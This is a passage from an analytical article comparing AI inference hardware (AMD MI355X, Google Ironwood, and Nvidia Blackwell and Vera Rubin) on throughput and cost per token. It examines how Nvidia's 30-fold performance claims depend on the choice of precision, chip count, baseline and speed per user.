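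AMD's results were much worse in FP4 with disaggregated serving. With 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the MI355X needed multi-token prediction to barely beat a B200 running SGLang without it. The MI355X also needed the technique to match a B200 running TensorRT-LLM without it, and did so only between about 60 and 120 tokens per second per user. Patel and colleagues call this a composability problem because AMD's optimizations worked well individually but poorly in combination, which is how large AI companies use them.

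AMD has since narrowed the gap. By June it claimed leading throughput per GPU on DeepSeek models, and in August the MI355X briefly matched the B200's performance per dollar in AgentX on DeepSeek V4 Pro. For MLPerf's September round, AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* lists validated DeepSeek-R1 results from AMD and its partners, along with a GPT-OSS-120B run across 72 MI355X GPUs.

### Google's Ironwood

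SemiAnalysis published the first outside measurements of Ironwood in September 2026. Ibarra and colleagues compared it with the B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B, a mixture-of-experts model, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. All three chips used FP8, without disaggregated serving or multi-token prediction. The throughput and cost figures count input tokens, and the costs are ownership costs for a large company that buys the chips.

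| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip at concurrency 256 (about 20 tokens per second per user) | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Mean wait for the first token at concurrency 256 | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

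Over most of the curve, Ironwood has less throughput than the Nvidia chips but costs less per token because its hourly price is lower. At concurrency 256 it also leads on throughput, by about 5%, and produces 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Its users also wait longest for the first token. Its cost advantage over the B200 is 19% at a fixed speed of 100 tokens per second, but 8% at a fixed response time, which includes that wait. The B200 is cheaper at response times around 30 seconds.

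The B300 does badly in this test because it costs more per hour than the B200, and running short prompts in FP8 makes little use of its larger memory and faster FP4 arithmetic.

Leaving out FP4 helped Ironwood, which has no native FP4 arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues say Nvidia still leads when its chips use that format. Google's software for outside customers lacked a fully optimized version of disaggregated serving. When a GB300 rack used the technique and Ironwood did not, the rack had about 30% more performance per dollar at medium response times, while Ironwood was competitive at short and long ones. Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to close that gap within months. Google also chose the model, and its engineers and partners had spent hundreds of hours tuning for it, so other models may run less well at first.

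### Internal, buyer's and rental prices

Ironwood's lead depends on the hourly price, which varies with who is paying. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 an hour. Their published ratios imply about $1.21 for a company that buys Ironwood, $1.73 for the B200 and $2.26 for the B300. At Google's internal cost, Ironwood's advantage in tokens per dollar at concurrency 256 rises to 77% over the B200 and 130% over the B300.

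Renters pay a third price, which includes the cloud company's margin. Using rental prices, Artificial Analysis reportedly found a very different ranking for an older group of chips. On Llama 3.3 70B, a million tokens cost $1.06 on the H100, $2.24 on the MI300X and $5.13 on Google's TPU v6e.

Applying the same rental margin to every chip would raise all the costs without changing the ranking. Google's margin would have to be extraordinary to explain by itself why the TPU is nearly five times as expensive as the H100, so much of the gap probably comes from the hardware and software. Ironwood has six times the v6e's memory, 4.5 times its bandwidth and native FP8 arithmetic. The models differ too. Llama 3.3 70B is dense, so the system must read all 70 billion parameters at every step. In a 16-bit format, the parameters take up 140 GB. They fit on one Ironwood chip but need at least five v6e chips,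 even before any context is stored. Ironwood also ran on new serving software that Google was still testing privately.

The older result is therefore poor evidence about Ironwood, but a renter can't determine which chip is cheaper from SemiAnalysis' ownership costs alone either. At 100 tokens per second per user, the published costs imply that Ironwood has about 14% less throughput than the B200. Under those test conditions, renting Ironwood saves money only if its hourly price is more than 14% below the B200's.

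## Nvidia's claims of 30-fold gains and what they compare

NVIDIA has three times claimed a 30-fold gain over its previous chips, for Blackwell in March 2024 and April 2025 and for Vera Rubin in August 2026. The Blackwell generation includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. Its predecessor, Hopper, includes the H100 and H200.

A GPU in the GB200 rack has about 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. The rest of a 30-fold gain has to come from the chip count, the number format, the network, the software, or the speed per user chosen for the comparison.

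### The 2024 projection

In March 2024 NVIDIA said the GB200 NVL72 would deliver up to 30 times the H100's performance on a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which NVIDIA calls GPT-MoE-1.8T. In a footnote on its product page, NVIDIA labels the figure "projected performance" and gives the conditions. Each request has 32,768 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. The first token has to arrive within 5 seconds and later ones every 50 milliseconds, or 20 tokens per second per user. The H100 servers communicate over InfiniBand, a data-center network much slower than NVLink.

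A month later, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, checked the claim with their own simulator. They describe the older chip in NVIDIA's keynote chart as an H200, although the product page names the H100. Their simplest objection was that NVIDIA had run the older chip in FP8 and the GB200 in FP4. NVIDIA had also run the B200 in FP8, though that chip supports FP4. With the older chip and the GB200 at the same precision, the 30-fold gain fell to about 18-fold.

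Patel and Nishball also objected to the chart's use of 64-way tensor parallelism, which they call the worst possible choice for the H200. This method splits every layer's calculations across 64 GPUs, which then have to exchange results several times per layer. An H200 server connects only eight GPUs over NVLink, so the other exchanges cross the slower network. In the simulation, the H200 lost about 23% of its throughput per chip when the split first went beyond eight GPUs, while the speed for each user rose from 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second. Throughput per chip dropped again beyond 16 GPUs and beyond 32.

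The 5-second limit also reduced the older H200's throughput. Because of its lower arithmetic speed, an H200 system would take far longer than 5 seconds to process a large batch of 32,768-token prompts, so it had to run small batches. With 512 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, under the same delay limits, the simulated gain was less than 8-fold.

Patel and Nishball still considered the scenario realistic apart from the mismatched precision. They suggested that agents might send longer prompts, relative to their answers, than NVIDIA's 32 to 1. They were right, since the median AgentX request has about 320 input tokens for every output token. But most of that input comes from the cache and skips prefill, so a limit on time to first token handicaps an older chip less than it would if all the input needed prefill.

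Even "per GPU" is a somewhat generous unit for Blackwell. Its GPU has about 1,600 square millimeters of silicon and Hopper's about 800.

### The 2025 MLPerf result

In April 2025 NVIDIA had measurements. NVIDIA's *Speed Demon* reports that the GB200 NVL72 had up to 30 times the H200 system's throughput on Llama 3.1 405B in MLPerf v5.0. The GB200 system had 72 GPUs and the H200 system had eight:

30 = 9 (number of chips) × 3.3 (throughput per chip)

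NVIDIA itself attributes the 30-fold gain to more than triple the performance per GPU and an NVLink domain nine times as large. But nine separate H200 servers would also have roughly nine times the throughput of one, so the ninefold factor is not evidence of a better chip or network.

In the same round, eight B200s had three times the throughput of eight H200s on the interactive version of Llama 2 70B, which supports the threefold gain per chip. Both Llama models are dense, so they can't benefit from wide expert parallelism. The two "30x" figures therefore have little in common. Patel and Nishball analyzed the 2024 claim as throughput per GPU on a mixture-of-experts model, and the closest equivalent in the 2025 result is a 3.3-fold gain per GPU.

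### SemiAnalysis' reversal

Early tests on mixture-of-experts models also showed gains well below 30-fold. Foster reports in *Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 Supercomputer Achieves 2.7× Faster Inference on DeepSeek V2* that SGLang's developers measured a gain of up to 2.7-fold over the H100 in early benchmarks. CoreWeave measured a gain of more than sixfold per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 when it compared four GB300 GPUs with 16 H100s. The H100s had to split each layer across two servers, a disadvantage similar to the one in Nvidia's 2024 chart.

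In February 2026 SemiAnalysis changed its mind about the 2024 claim and concluded that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, had promised too little. Patel and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1 at 116 tokens per second per user and found that throughput per chip was up to 98 times the H100's on the GB200 and up to 100 times on the GB300. The Blackwell chips ran in FP4 and the H100 in FP8. When both ran in FP8, the GB300's throughput was up to 65 times the H100's. This time the H100 used disaggregated serving, wide expert parallelism and multi-token prediction.

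But the H100 was almost at the end of its trade-off curve. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs H100* has three comparison points, with rising speed per user from left to right:

| Measure | Slowest point | Middle point | Fastest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 throughput per chip | 5,383 | 4,419 | 2,387 |
| H100 throughput per chip | 269 | 77 | 23 |
| Ratio | 20x | 57x | 102x |
| Requests in progress on the H100 system | 584 | 57 | 8 |
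| H100 cost per million tokens | $1.35 | $4.66 | $15.63 |

The last two ratios are close to those of Patel and colleagues, who found up to 55-fold at 75 tokens per second and 98-fold at 116, so the speeds are probably similar too. The ratio grew fivefold between the slowest and fastest points because the H100 lost 91% of its throughput, while the GB200 lost a little over half.

At 116 tokens per second each, eight users receive about 930 tokens per second in total. Each H100 handles 23 tokens per second, so serving them takes around 40 chips, or more if that figure includes input tokens. Hardly anyone would run a service that needs five chips per user and costs more than $15 per million tokens. The 98-fold gain is real, but it mainly shows that the H100 was unsuited to this model at that speed.

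It is also a poor test of the 2024 claim, which was for 20 tokens per second per user. Patel and colleagues found a 9.7-fold gain per dollar at 40 tokens per second and a 65-fold gain at 116. If the ratio of hourly costs was the same at both speeds, the gain per chip was about 15-fold at 40 tokens per second and probably smaller at 20. But DeepSeek-R1 is much smaller than the 1.8-trillion-parameter model, and NVIDIA's prompts were longer, so these results don't refute the original figure either.

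In Patel and colleagues' price list for DeepSeek-R1, the provider in the middle served the model at about 35 tokens per second per user. At that speed, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the B200 with multi-token prediction had a lower cost than any other chip, including the rack-scale systems.

### How much depends on the choice of H100 or H200

SemiAnalysis also publishes comparisons in which both systems use FP8, again with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The costs below use its July 2026 estimates of ownership cost.

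| Comparison | Speed per user | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar | Requests on the older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 over H100 | 54 | 11x | 7x | 95 |
| GB200 over H100 | 77 | 26x | 16x | 31 |
| GB200 over H100 | 100 | 32x | 20x | 16 |
| GB300 over H200 | 57 | 6.6x | 3.5x | 109 |
| GB300 over H200 | 94 | 7.3x | 3.8x | 8 |
| GB300 over H200 | 130 | 5.6x | 2.9x | 4 |

The H200 is a Hopper chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, yet the GB300's lead over it never reaches eightfold, probably because the H200 has more memory. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up about 671 GB in FP8. Eight H100s have 640 GB, so the model has to span at least two servers even before storing any context. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB and can run it within one NVLink network, which suits an operator serving a few users quickly.

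There are enough measurements at about 95 tokens per second per user to split the whole gain into steps. The GB300's FP8 figure comes from SemiAnalysis' comparison with the H200, and its FP4 figure from SemiAnalysis' comparison with AMD's MI300X.

| System | Precision | Speed per user | Throughput per chip | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP8 | 97 | 154 | – |
| H200 | FP8 | 94 | 779 | 5.0x |
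| GB300 NVL72 | FP8 | 94 | 5,667 | 7.3x |
| GB300 NVL72 | FP4 | 95 | 12,350 | 2.2x |

These steps multiply to an 80-fold gain. More memory within the Hopper generation accounts for a factor of five, and the number format for just over two. The middle step combines a faster chip with the rack's network. SemiAnalysis compared the GB300 rack with B300s in ordinary servers and found that the rack had 1.9 times the throughput per chip at 73 tokens per second per user and 3.7 times at 126. At 95 tokens per second per user, the network therefore probably accounted for a factor of between two and three, and the chip and its software for a similar factor.

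The network's value also changes with the software. In February 2026, the GB200 had almost no lead over the B200 at 130 tokens per second per user. By May, it had a 4.4-fold lead at 125 tokens per second per user in FP4, with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. Both systems used multi-token prediction in May, which may have moved the GB200's advantage to higher speeds.

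In August 2026 NVIDIA claimed that the GB300's throughput per megawatt was up to 40 times the H200's on DeepSeek-R1 with fixed request lengths, up to 15 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro in AgentX and about 80 times on Kimi K3 in AgentX. SemiAnalysis' FP8 data for DeepSeek-R1 imply a ratio of only 3.6 to 4.7. FP4 would roughly double that, so much of the remaining difference probably comes from the point on the curve at which the systems are compared.

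Kimi K3 is too large for one eight-GPU H200 server, as DeepSeek-R1 was for an H100 server. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up almost 1,500 GB in a 4-bit format. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains that Hopper also needs specially tuned routines for this model and that nobody has written them, so the 80-fold figure partly reflects how much work engineers have put into the software for each chip.

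### Gains per year

To turn a total gain into a yearly rate, take the root for the number of years. NVIDIA announced the H100 in 2022 and the GB300 in 2025. With Patel and colleagues' gains per dollar, three years give:

- at 40 tokens per second per user: 9.7^(1/3) ≈ 2.1 times per year
- at 116 tokens per second per user: 65^(1/3) ≈ 4.0 times per year

The annual rate of gain depends almost as much on the dates used as on the speeds compared. Patel and colleagues measured both chips in February 2026, nearly four years after the H100's announcement. Spread over four years, the gains drop to 1.8-fold and 2.8-fold a year. Starting from the H200, which NVIDIA announced in 2023, the FP8 gains of 2.9- to 3.8-fold per dollar equal 1.7- to 2.0-fold a year. If the GB300 is allowed to use FP4, the gain at about 95 tokens per second rises to 2.9-fold a year.

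A rate of about twofold is the better guide for services at ordinary speeds, because the fourfold rate is measured against an H100 service that would have been too expensive for almost any customer.

### Vera Rubin against Blackwell

In July 2026 CoreWeave published the first measurements of Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's successor to the GB300 rack. CoreWeave reported that it produced 10 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as the GB200 on DeepSeek-R1 at the same speed per user. Both systems used FP4, multi-token prediction, disaggregated serving and wide expert parallelism, so the number format and serving techniques don't explain the gain.

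The age of the software explains much of it. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) point out that CoreWeave used GB200 results from 2025. They recalculated their own July 2026 results to match CoreWeave's method, which counts only output tokens but includes the power of every GPU. The ratios below are approximate.

| Speed per user | Per megawatt, over 2025 GB200 | Per megawatt, over July 2026 GB300 | Per dollar, over 2025 GB200 | Per dollar, over July 2026 GB200 |
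|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | under 3x at low speeds | 2x | just over 2x at low speeds | 1.5x |
| 150 | 10x | – | 8x | – |
| 200 | 6x | 4x | 5x | 3x |
| 300 | – | 5.4x | – | GB200 can't reach it |

The gains per dollar are smaller because Vera Rubin costs more to own. Ibarra and colleagues estimate $3.57 per GPU-hour, against $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. The 5.4-fold gain is another figure from the end of a curve, measured at 300 tokens per second, where the GB300 is at its last point and barely usable. At 350 tokens per second, only Vera Rubin can serve the model, for $4.18 per million output tokens.

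One argument for the 2025 baseline is that Vera Rubin's software is new, so comparing it with the GB200's early software puts both chips at a similar age and helps engineers assess the design. But someone buying capacity in July 2026 could choose a GB300 with a year of improvements, and Vera Rubin's lead over that was about twofold at most speeds in use. CoreWeave tested an engineering sample, and SemiAnalysis hadn't verified the results. Ibarra and colleagues expect Vera Rubin to do better on larger models and longer contexts, where its memory bandwidth, 2.8 times the GB300's, should help more.

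NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, from August 2026, reports up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token. NVIDIA ran the test itself, using DeepSeek V4 Pro on the AgentX workload, and the 30-fold figure is for 160 tokens per second per user. In November, its technical article still described the results as pending review by SemiAnalysis, so they remain NVIDIA's own measurements.

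Vera Rubin's lead was smaller per dollar than per megawatt in July but, oddly, larger in August. The two maximums may come from different speeds, or NVIDIA may assume different hourly costs.

For DeepSeek-R1 at a similar speed, the July data suggest that Vera Rubin's lead is between twofold and fourfold. Longer context would favor Vera Rubin, but 2.8 times the bandwidth and twice the FP4 arithmetic speed don't easily explain a tenfold increase in its lead. The GB300 may have been near the end of its AgentX curve, as the H100 was in February. NVIDIA's provisional Kimi K3 results from November show how such a ratio can arise, since they imply a 28-fold gain in output per chip but compare two systems under very different loads.

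Gains in MLPerf are much smaller. For the September 2026 round, NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin reached up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput. On DeepSeek-R1, the gains calculated from per-chip scores are 1.7-fold in the offline scenario, 2.3-fold in the server scenario and 2.5-fold in the interactive scenario, so the 3.7-fold figure probably comes from another model. Even the interactive scenario's minimum speed is well below the 160 tokens per second per user in NVIDIA's AgentX claim.

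### Do agents need the fast end of the curve?

NVIDIA defends these comparisons by arguing that AI agents operate at the fast end. An agent calls the model many times in a row, so delays add up over a task. Citing the model marketplace OpenRouter, NVIDIA says an agent uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. CoreWeave likewise argues that speed per user determines whether an agent feels instant or sluggish.

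With AgentX's median of 444 output tokens per request, an agent that makes 50 calls in a row generates about 22,000 tokens. Generating them takes more than ten minutes at 35 tokens per second and a little over two minutes at 160.

Slow answers can also tie up other expensive equipment. Patel and colleagues give the example of an agent whose tools run on a $3.3 million NVL72 rack. If the model is 2.5 times slower, the operator needs 2.5 times as many racks to do the same work, which adds nearly $5 million. A faster model could then cost less overall, even at a higher price per token.

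Customers do pay for speed, as Anthropic's fast mode shows, but Ibarra and colleagues note that 150 tokens per second was still about 50% faster than the fast modes of leading models in July 2026. NVIDIA's figure of 160 tokens per second was therefore a bet on a service that most customers weren't yet buying, and such speed is of little use to an agent that works overnight.

Going from 35 to 160 tokens per second also saves only about 10 seconds on a 444-token answer, while the wait for the first token in AgentX can be several times as long as that. NVIDIA recommends measuring speed with this wait included, but doesn't specify whether its figure of 160 tokens per second includes it.
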